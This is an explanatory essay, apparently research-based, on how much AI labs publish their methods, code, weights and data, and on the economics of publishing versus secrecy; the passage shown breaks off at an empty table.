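# Whether competition, regulation or a shortage of compute would lead AI labs to publish more research

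## What an AI lab can publish and what it can withhold

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, decide how much of each piece of research to make public. In the 2010s the leading labs published most of their methods as scientific papers, often with the code. They now keep many methods to themselves, and companies have published less research since a peak between 2018 and 2021.

Competition might lead AI labs to publish more again, if openness wins them customers or recruits. Governments might require or reward publication. A shortage of computing power might also encourage it, because a lab with strong researchers and few chips cannot use all of its own ideas and so might gain more by sharing them than by keeping them secret. It isn't obvious that any of the three would lead to more publication, and labs also cite competition as a reason for secrecy.

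Whether AI labs would publish more research depends on what counts as publishing. A company can let anyone download a model but explain almost nothing about how it built the model, or it can explain a technique in full without releasing a model.

### What goes into a large model

A large language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. To produce good weights, a lab needs compute, data, methods and staff who know how to combine them.

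Compute is the computing power a lab can use to run experiments, train models and serve users. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI used about half of its compute that year for research and training and the rest to answer users' requests.

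Data is the text, images and other material that a model learns from, after the lab has filtered and mixed it. A method is a technique for building or training models, described well enough that a skilled team could reuse it. Methods include the training procedure and the architecture, which is the pattern of calculations that uses the model's weights. Know-how is what staff have learned by trial and error but never written down, such as which promising settings fail in a large training run.

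A paper can convey a method in full, and it can describe the data or link to it. It can convey only part of the know-how, and it can't supply compute. A lab that reads other labs' papers also still has to run its own experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, although they are free to copy whatever their rivals publish.

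Much of what labs now disclose appears in technical reports, which companies write about their own models. These reports are not peer reviewed and may omit the methods used. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), they usually outline a model's innovations and test results but give too little detail for anyone to replicate the model.

### The levels of disclosure

A lab can disclose the existence of a result, its benchmark scores, the method, the code, the weights and the training data, listed here from least to most revealing. A rival gains something different from each.

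A rival that knows only that something works can use that knowledge to decide where to focus its experiments. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem step by step before answering), several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In both cases the imitators had a little public information beyond the fact that the system worked.

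Benchmark scores, which are results on standard tests, also show how large an advance is and in which areas. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score of 86.4% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, up from 70.0% for its predecessor, and 67.0% on a set of programming tasks, up from 48.1%. Rivals can use such figures as targets but cannot reproduce them, and outsiders have trouble checking them. *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) quotes a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face who found it hard to rely on results that she could not verify or replicate.

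A competent team can implement a technique itself once it has the method. For example, TurboQuant is a Google technique for shrinking the working memory that a language model fills as it reads a long text. It randomly rotates each vector of numbers, which makes the values more uniform, and then rounds them to a small precomputed set, so that each takes up about 3 bits instead of 16. West, in *Google Dropped TurboQuant Two Weeks Ago. The Community Already Made It Usable*, counted five independent implementations by 7 April 2026, before Google had released any code. This count comes from one developer's blog post, and the two weeks in its title run from Google's promotion of the work. The paper itself had been public for almost a year, according to a newsletter article, *TurboQuant*, so a published method can go unused until somebody draws attention to it. After the promotion, other companies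 went beyond copying. AMD, a chip maker, adapted the technique to its own hardware, replaced the random rotation with a faster and more accurate one, and dropped a component of the original.

Inference code, which runs a finished model, is easy to confuse with training code, which produces one. Training code contains all the small choices that a paper leaves out, and a rival with enough compute can run it. Judging by TurboQuant, a skilled team can often reproduce the work without the code, so having it mostly saves time.

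A rival that downloads a model's weights can run the model, train it further and sell services based on it without learning how the developer produced them. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), access to weights is the key to repurposing a model, but users cannot rebuild it from scratch without the training code and data. The weights may be all that customers want. When Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, it said it did so because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it to their own data.

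Training data is the last level. A rival with the data, the code and enough compute can repeat the whole training process or reuse the data for its own model, and researchers can check whether test questions were in the training data. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, adds that intermediate saved versions of a model let others verify the training and study how the model changed during it. Few releases go this far, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss public research effort, does. Its developers released the weights, training code and evaluation code and identified every training dataset, all of which are public.

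Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also bypasses these levels. *Learning to Reason* (2025) describes training two models of about 12 billion parameters on the written-out reasoning of two stronger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's R1. Both sources gave similar accuracy in mathematics, but the models trained on gpt-oss's reasoning needed only a quarter as much output. Distilled models can still score lower than the original. In figures that Epoch AI collected, R1 scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. But distillation requires only outputs, which a lab that sells access to a model gives to anyone who pays, so the lab can keep a method secret and still lose part of the advantage it gave. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies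 of distilling its Claude models.

### Weights without method, and method without weights

Labs often release a model's weights without disclosing everything at the levels below them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accompanied two models with freely downloadable weights. It describes the architecture in detail, as it had to, because nobody can run the weights without knowing the architecture. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and 36 layers, each with 128 specialised sub-networks, of which four are active at a time. The card describes the training data as "trillions of tokens" (word fragments) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It says the models were taught to reason with techniques similar to those behind OpenAI's o3 model, but does not explain those techniques. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) concludes that the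 information behind both architecture and training is closed, which is about right for the training but too harsh for the architecture.

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Among the 27 open-weight releases (those whose weights anyone can download), none came with training code and none met more than 10 requirements. Mistral 7B, a popular French model, met one. The 14 releases that Islam and Zaman class as open source or reproducible met between 14 and 18, but part of that gap comes from the classification itself, because access to code and data determines both a release's class and some of its points. The audit also covers only pretraining. DeepSeek's models met between three and six requirements, yet the company published GRPO, a technique for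 the later, reasoning stage of training. Blankvoort describes how other developers quickly adopted GRPO while DeepSeek's dataset stayed obscure.

Many companies and commentators call open-weight models "open source", although the two differ. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for releases that include everything needed for independent reproduction, including the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, accepts sufficiently detailed information about the data instead, a choice that remains contested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says Meta's Llama models fall short of being open source because they come with only inference code and have restrictive licences.

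*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), written mostly by researchers at Google, introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer relates every word of a text directly to every other word instead of reading them in sequence. The paper gave the equations, the number and width of the layers, the formula for the learning rate, the datasets (standard public collections of translated sentences) and the hardware (eight chips for three and a half days). It also linked to the training code. It did not include trained weights, but others could build on the work without them, as OpenAI did with its GPT series.

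### From OpenAI's founding to GPT-4

OpenAI began as a non-profit with openness as part of its appeal. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage researchers to publish "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and to share any patents with the world. A later mission statement, from when OpenAI had about 60 researchers and engineers, included the sentence "We will not keep information private for private benefit". The company was more guarded in its Charter of April 2018, which forecast that safety and security concerns would reduce traditional publishing.

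The first test came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, dataset and training code out of concern that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. The method was already largely known, since GPT-2 was by OpenAI's own account a direct scale-up of its predecessor. OpenAI also said that others could reproduce the work, and that it hoped to limit who did so at first and give the field time for discussion. It released a mid-sized version in May and the largest one, with its code and weights, in November. By then others had replicated it. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item from that year, reported that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model,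 and that two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling had done it in August.

OpenAI kept its models' weights closed from GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, though it still published a research paper on GPT-3. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was a larger break from open publication. It describes GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style" model trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback, but omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Even its graph of performance against compute rescales the compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1, which prevents readers from working out the true amount.

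| Release | Method | Training code | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer paper, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Not in the paper | Public datasets |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | In outline | No | Small version only | No |
| GPT-4, 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Architecture only | No | Yes | No |
| Apertus 1.5, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without saying how much each mattered. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, gave both in an interview quoted by Harrison and colleagues. He said that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and the field was competitive, and that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, sharing it had been a mistake ("Flat out, we were wrong"). Outsiders tended to believe the first reason more than the second.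 *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports the observation that labs became secretive just as their models became worth money. That timing fits the competitive explanation but does not rule out the safety one, because the same gains in ability made models both more profitable and more dangerous.

### Capability research and safety research

Capability research makes models more capable, or cheaper to train and run. Safety research is work on making models behave as intended, or on measuring and limiting their dangers. A lab has less to lose by publishing safety research. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expected that sharing safety research would matter more as publishing in general declined. It now runs a separate blog for this work. The opening post, *Hello World*, states that the aim is to share research that would otherwise have stayed unpublished.

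The gpt-oss model card shows the difference within one document. OpenAI devoted under five pages to how it built the models and nearly twenty to safety testing. It named the technique that taught the models to refuse harmful requests and cited a paper on it, but it described the technique that taught them to reason only by comparing it to the one used for o3.

Some research is relevant to safety and also commercially valuable. The GPT-4 report discusses only one piece of engineering at any length, a way to predict a large model's performance from small ones. OpenAI fitted the curve L = aCᵇ + c, where L is a model's error and C its training compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. OpenAI presented such forecasts as important for safety, but they also save a lab from wasting an expensive training run. A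 count of "safety papers" can therefore include work with commercial value, and a lab has some freedom in how it labels what it releases.

### What it means to be short of compute

A frontier lab is a company whose best models match or nearly match the most capable models anyone has built. A compute-poor lab has roughly a tenth or less of the compute of the frontier labs it competes with. Epoch AI uses about the same ratio and gives MiniMax and Zhipu AI as examples. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two combined.

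An absolute threshold for calling a lab compute-poor would go out of date within months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 17 times as many two years later. A lab that stayed at 103,000 would have gone from matching OpenAI to having about 6% of its compute. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five frontier developers in the same estimates, was well behind at the end of 2025 but not compute-poor, with the equivalent of 615,000 chips, about a third of OpenAI's total.

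If all labs adopt a published method that makes training twice as efficient, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute can still do only a tenth as much training as that rival.

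## How much AI companies publish now

Nobody counts the methods that AI companies publish or withhold, so researchers rely on indirect measures. They have counted conference papers and what particular companies release about generative AI, and they have scored companies on how much they disclose about their main models. All three measures have fallen from an earlier high, but part of each fall may be due to how it was measured.

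### Conference papers

AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which review submissions much as journals do in other sciences. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. For each paper, the model recorded whether any author worked for a company and which of seven things that help others repeat the work the paper provided: code, public datasets, an outline of the algorithm, the split between training and test data, the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings. The team checked 160 papers by hand and found that the model had classified about 96% of the affiliations correctly.

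Industry's share of the papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell markedly. Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers also fell, but the graph they cite shows percentages, and the conferences were growing quickly, from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024. Industry's share would have had to fall by more than about 45% for companies to publish fewer papers in 2024 than in 2021. A safer conclusion is that companies' output did not keep pace with universities'. "Industry" here means any company, including those that build no large models, and a paper counts if it has at least one corporate co-author.

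From 2018 onwards, industry papers were on the whole better documented than academic ones, reversing the earlier pattern. Coakley and colleagues compared the two groups on each of the seven aids, at each conference, in each year. Industry papers came out ahead in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a gap small enough to be chance, but most of the academic leads came early and most of the industry leads came late. In 2024, academic papers still shared code more often at nearly all of the five conferences, while industry papers did better on public datasets and data splits. Industry papers have therefore improved least where sharing would help rivals most, since code is much more useful to a rival than the name of a public dataset.

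Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research, written by people with academic backgrounds who follow academic standards. Companies may also publish, with code, when the material no longer gives them an edge or when publishing helps their reputation. If so, documentation would have improved because the closely guarded work dropped out of the sample. The team did not test this explanation, but conference rules do not explain the improvement any better. Four of the five conferences introduced documentation checklists, starting in 2019, but the trend began earlier and did not generally speed up afterwards.

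In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked at company funding instead of authors' employers, searching the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. This measure includes university work that a company paid for and misses company work whose authors did not mention funding. The share still began to fall at about the same time as the share of industry authors, but the two studies are not fully independent because both include four of the same conferences.

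Gnewuch and Ruas's data end in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year. The commercial race that followed may have prolonged the decline, but it cannot have started it. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies moved to cheaper and faster outlets. For example, Meta released its report on the first LLaMA model only on a public server for unreviewed papers, and OpenAI presented ChatGPT on its own website. They also mention cost-cutting and the pandemic, which made such servers more popular. If they are right about the outlets, conference figures exaggerate the fall in publishing. Companies still had an audience for their research. The median industry-funded paper from 2018 to 2022 had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with no funding.

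### Papers by individual companies

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked beyond conferences. They searched an open database of research for work on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and added research papers and posts from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. They found 2,540 company papers, of which 383 were about safety and reliability. (Their table gives 2,157 for "all" company papers, but the totals elsewhere only add up if that figure leaves out the 383.)

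Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half the paper's citations.

| Company | Papers, 2020 to March 2025 | Citations per paper | Total citations (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 72 | 69.5 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 | 12.0 |
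| Meta | 64 | 196 | 12.6 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 | 17.7 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 | 8.1 |

Google published more papers than any of the six universities, the most productive of which was Carnegie Mellon, with 878. The rest of the ranking is less reliable. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, so Meta's total is too low, and they counted posts on companies' own sites only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

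Output fell between 2023 and 2024 at several of these institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. But it also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't have commercial products to protect. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew by 36% in the same year, so the universities' decline is probably due to recent papers that the database had not yet added, rather than a large drop in the number written. Missing papers would exaggerate DeepMind's decline too, but they don't explain why its output fell further than the others'. Strauss and colleagues point to reports that the lab was holding papers back for competitive reasons, and to its change from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

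Safety and reliability papers made up about 17% of company output after the credit was divided, compared with 12% at the universities. The category includes bias, privacy and security, so it is broader than what is usually called safety research. Most of the companies' work in it concerned testing models or shaping their behaviour before release. Only 4% of all company papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, a gap that Strauss and colleagues attribute partly to commercial incentives. These figures cover only the safety work that companies released, and a company could publish more safety papers every year while withholding a growing share of its findings.

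### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to measure how much a company has disclosed about a particular model, which paper counts cannot show. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT give each company's main model one point for each of 100 items that the company adequately discloses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023.

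| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Up |
| Writer | Low 70s | Up |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI | About 40 on average | −5, −6, −2, −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| xAI | 14 | New |
| Midjourney | 14 | New |

The drop of 17 points overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues rewrote the items for 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Companies that cooperate also tend to score better. In 2024 the team asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and these reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, 74% of the companies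 that the team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

Some companies' scores fell too far for these reasons to explain. Mistral and Anthropic both stopped preparing their own reports, yet Anthropic lost 5 points and Mistral lost 37. Meta prepared its own report and still lost 29. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, it had fallen from first to last by 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time. Google published its Gemini 2.5 report so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. In a few cases, companies withheld information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

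Even so, the total score is a poor guide to whether a company publishes its methods. Only three of the 100 items are classed as "methods": the stages of training, the objective of each stage, and access to the code. A handful of others cover architecture and data processing. Most of the rest cover subjects such as energy use, data workers' pay, usage policies and incident reporting, which are important to the public but of little use to a rival lab. DeepSeek scored 32, although other developers quickly adopted its GRPO training technique. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, and none is a frontier lab.

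Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points in the group of items covering basic information about the model, including its size and architecture. Companies that offer their model weights for download did better on average than those that don't, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more widely used, averaged 30.

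### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, citing seven current and former research scientists at the lab. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, by the same account, the lab held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

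One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google published the transformer architecture in full in 2017.

According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind replied that it still shares much of its research. The count by Strauss and colleagues supports this. Google published 969 papers on generative AI alone, or about 185 a year, counting only its share of papers written with outside co-authors. DeepMind's reply and the researchers' complaints can both be true, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers while delaying the few that matter most to its products.

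The embargo and the approval requirement also affect the counts differently. The embargo moves papers into a later period, so the annual total recovers once the delay is routine, whereas a paper that isn't approved never appears. Six months is a long time in a field where several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A method is less useful to rivals if it is published after they have found their own version, but it would still add as much to an annual count as one published earlier.

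The evidence for these rules comes from anonymous staff who spoke to one newspaper, and other outlets mostly repeated its account. The evidence is still fairly credible, because seven people described the changes, DeepMind did not deny changing its policy, and the lab's output had already dropped more sharply than its peers' in 2024.

None of the large American labs appears to have announced a return to freer publication since then. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from January 2026, describes companies withholding research they might once have shared, which slows the spread of ideas between them. OpenAI's safety blog is a partial exception, limited to work with less commercial value. The most recent change at DeepMind concerns what staff may say and leaves the review of papers as it was. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* reported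 that Google, which had used contract clauses restricting criticism for life, had changed the contracts of new hires. Researchers were still asking it to amend the older contracts.

### What the counts miss

Companies now publish much of their research outside conferences. Neither conference study includes blog posts or technical reports. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from OpenAI and Anthropic, but left out system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. If a lab moved all its work from conferences to its own website, it would seem from the two conference studies to have stopped publishing, while Strauss and colleagues' data would show no change.

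Counting papers also gives minor and major papers equal weight. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI work they did capture had 17,709 in total, so including the missing paper would have raised the company's citations by nearly three quarters but its paper count by only one. Citations are a better guide to usefulness, but they take years to build up, and popular software and datasets also attract them. They also can't measure research that a company decided not to release.

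The number of papers a company publishes can change when researchers move, even if its publication policy stays the same. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind has been losing researchers to rivals and start-ups. When a researcher leaves for a firm that does not publish, DeepMind's count falls and the new employer's count doesn't rise.

The most serious gap in the data is that nobody outside the companies knows how much research they do. Their compute has grown greatly, in OpenAI's case about 17-fold in two years. If a lab runs many times more experiments than before but publishes the same number of papers, it is probably withholding a larger share of what it learns, and this would not show up in a count of its papers.

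It is therefore uncertain whether companies publish fewer papers in total than they did in 2020, and they may publish more. There is much stronger evidence that leading companies disclose less about how they build their best models. Overlooked blog posts and reports are unlikely to account for this apparent decline, because Google and OpenAI both submitted their own reports for the 2025 index and could have included anything they had already published. They still earned no points for basic information such as the size and architecture of their main models. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI described GPT-3 in a research paper.

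## How a company decides between publishing and secrecy

A company that finds a better way to train models can earn extra profit for as long as its rivals lack the method. If it publishes the method, it gives up that advantage in exchange for other gains, such as a better reputation or improvements that outsiders make. The better choice depends on how much the company can earn from the secret, how long the secret will last and how much the company would gain by publishing.

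### A simple model of the choice

A short calculation shows how these quantities interact. It is an illustration, and its figures are invented.

Suppose a secret method earns a company v dollars a month more than it would earn if its rivals had the method too. The secret ends when a rival rediscovers the method or somebody leaks it, which happens at a constant rate of k per month. The chance that the method is still secret after t months is then e⁻ᵏᵗ, and the secret lasts 1/k months on average, so keeping it has an expected value of v/k dollars. If B is the benefit of publishing, minus the cost of preparing the paper, the company does better to publish when B is greater than v/k.

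Suppose keeping a result secret is worth $10 million a month to a company (v) and publishing it is worth $60 million (B). The company publishes if it expects the secret to last 4 months, because secrecy would then be worth only $40 million, and keeps the secret if it expects it to last 12 months, because secrecy would then be worth $120 million. The break-even point is 6 months.

The figure v covers only the advantage of being the only company with the method, because a company that publishes a way to halve its training costs still halves its own costs. Releasing weights needs a separate calculation, because a lab that charges for access to a model could lose those sales by releasing the weights, even if it had already published everything about the training.

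Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on "strategic" papers makes no sense if v and k are constant. A secret that has survived for six months then has the same expected remaining life as it had on the first day, so the company faces the same choice. If publishing is the better choice after six months, it was also the better choice at the start. A plan to publish after T months is worth v/k + e⁻ᵏᵀ(B − v/k), provided that the company gains nothing by publishing a method that rivals already have. This amount always lies between v/k, the value of permanent secrecy, and B, the value of publishing at once, so an embargo can't beat the better of those two options.

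| Secret (values in $ million) | Publish at once | Publish after six months | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected life of 4 months | 60 | 44 | 40 |
| Expected life of 12 months | 60 | 84 | 120 |
| Expected life of 12 months, but v drops to $2 million after month six | 60 | 84 | 62 |

An embargo is the best choice only in the last row, where the secret's value falls with time. This is plausible in AI, because a newer technique may replace the old one, or several rivals may be close to finding it, as happened after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. DeepMind's six-month embargo suggests that it expects a method to lose much of its competitive value within about that time, although six months may just be a convenient round number. The provision about late publication matters too, because a company that could still collect all of B after a rival had found the method would lose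 nothing by waiting.

### What publishing brings in

Economists have long asked why companies publish science that their competitors can use. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) examined 3,807 American manufacturing firms and about 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015. They used patent citations to trace who used the science. They counted a citation in the firm's own patent as internal use and a citation in a rival's patent as a spillover, a benefit to a company that had not paid for the research.

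Arora and colleagues found that firms published more when their own inventions used the research and less when rivals' inventions did. A body of published research also added more to a firm's stock market value if the firm used it, and less if rivals used it. The researchers compared each firm with itself over time and used changes in tax credits to isolate the effect of rivals' patenting, but they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

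In their model, two firms compete and one of them does research. The research lowers that firm's cost of innovating, but some of it spills over and lowers the rival's cost too. The firm does research until the last dollar spent saves only as much as it costs, counting profits lost to a stronger rival as part of the cost. Spillovers always make research less valuable to the firm, but they may or may not reduce how much it does, because each firm reacts to the other's innovations. The finding that firms with more spillovers publish less is therefore informative, since the theory alone doesn't predict it.

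Many discoveries made at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the 1970s benefited Apple, Microsoft and 3Com, but the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business, earned back what Xerox had invested. The case for publishing has since weakened. An American Economic Association summary of a paper by Arora and colleagues reports that in 1990 a company's own patents and its rivals' patents cited its research equally often, but by 2015 rivals' patents were twice as likely to cite it. In the version of the paper published in 2021, Arora and colleagues expect firms that become more sensitive to rivals' use of their research to devote less of their R&D to research.

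This evidence has an important limit when applied to AI labs, because Arora and colleagues assume that companies normally publish their research, and so they take fewer papers to mean less research. AI labs do more research than ever and hold some of it back. The study supports the idea that a firm is worse off when rivals use its research, but it does not measure how much firms keep secret in response.

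The benefits that make up B are harder to measure. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work in which publishing improved a firm's reputation with investors, customers and regulators. Publishing can also help with hiring. Customers may value disclosure because a business that builds on a model wants to know how it works and where it fails. The companies that scored highest on the 2025 transparency index sell mainly to businesses, but few of the index's items concern methods, so their customers may want information that would reveal little to rivals.

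Outsiders can also improve a published method. Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003), in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, cite earlier studies which found that users of a product often invent improvements to it and openly reveal them, even to competitors. A manufacturer can then refine the invention and sell the better version to everyone, including the inventor. Harhoff and colleagues use a game-theoretic model to study when users profit from revealing their inventions, and find that they do under realistic conditions.

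Something similar happened when AMD improved TurboQuant, Google's technique for saving memory. Google can benefit if other companies publish such improvements or build them into products it buys. But the innovators in Harhoff and colleagues' article profit from using an invention, while an AI lab also sells the result. A lab is like a user when it works on chips, networks and software tools, so the argument for free revealing is stronger there than for work on what makes its model better than others, where the lab is like a manufacturer.

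A lab can also gain through complements, the goods people use together with its product. If it publishes its architecture and others adopt it, chip and software makers have a reason to optimise their products for it. The lab's costs then fall, and its customers find more tools that work with its models. Wider adoption increases this benefit, but it also means the lab has given more away.

The last benefit is learning from others. In 1989 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm has to do its own research to understand and use outside knowledge, an ability they called absorptive capacity. They found evidence that American manufacturers spent more on R&D in fields where outside knowledge was harder to learn from. This helps explain why a company does research that others could supply, but not why it publishes, because a secretive lab can read papers just as well.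 Publishing adds to absorptive capacity only if it gives researchers better access to colleagues elsewhere, or leads others to write papers that build directly on the lab's methods.

Later work has also cast doubt on how much firms respond to outside science. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that advances in abstract knowledge alone produced little or no response in corporate research, whereas people trained at universities did help firms innovate. American companies also set up their first research labs when the country's universities were still behind the world's best (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*), so there was less science at home to absorb. For an AI lab, this part of B is probably small unless publishing brings in people as well as ideas.

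### How much secret methods are worth

Nobody outside the labs can observe v. Researchers have instead tried to work out how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from methods, and have reached seemingly opposite answers.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide score differences into four parts: the model's training compute, progress that all developers shared, a fixed advantage for each developer, and a remainder specific to the model. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first part of the period, to GPT-4.5, the top model in the last.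 Shared progress over the same period was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5.

Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Some developers matched the results of small developers with about a sixtieth of the compute. The compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among the main developers, and their own techniques contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress did.

Even at the frontier, a small share of performance can be worth a lot of money. The regression coefficients imply that Meta would have needed about 2.2 times as much compute as OpenAI to reach the same score. That is minor next to a 5,000-fold increase, but a rival making up the difference with hardware would need more than twice as many chips. The estimate is very uncertain, and the margins of error for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so wide that the data are compatible with no advantage over small developers.

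Anthropic's chief science officer took a different view in December 2026, when he published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that this count includes the later stages of training. A reply to that post points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

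Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. They took their figures for large closed models from a website that estimates them, because the companies don't disclose them. The GPT-4.5 figure looks too high. Our World in Data reports that Epoch AI's highest estimate for any model is 9.4 × 10²⁶, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a year and a half after GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used no more than that, compute at the frontier grew less than 1,200-fold over the period. In the regression, GPT-4.5 also appears unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, which is what an overestimate of its compute would produce. Correcting the figure would probably not overturn the result. At the same estimated return to compute, a 1,200-fold increase would still account for most of the improvement. Compute was also the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues left out all the models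 with estimates from that website.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different models. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The gains from this stage have been large. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's post, gives scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

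| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
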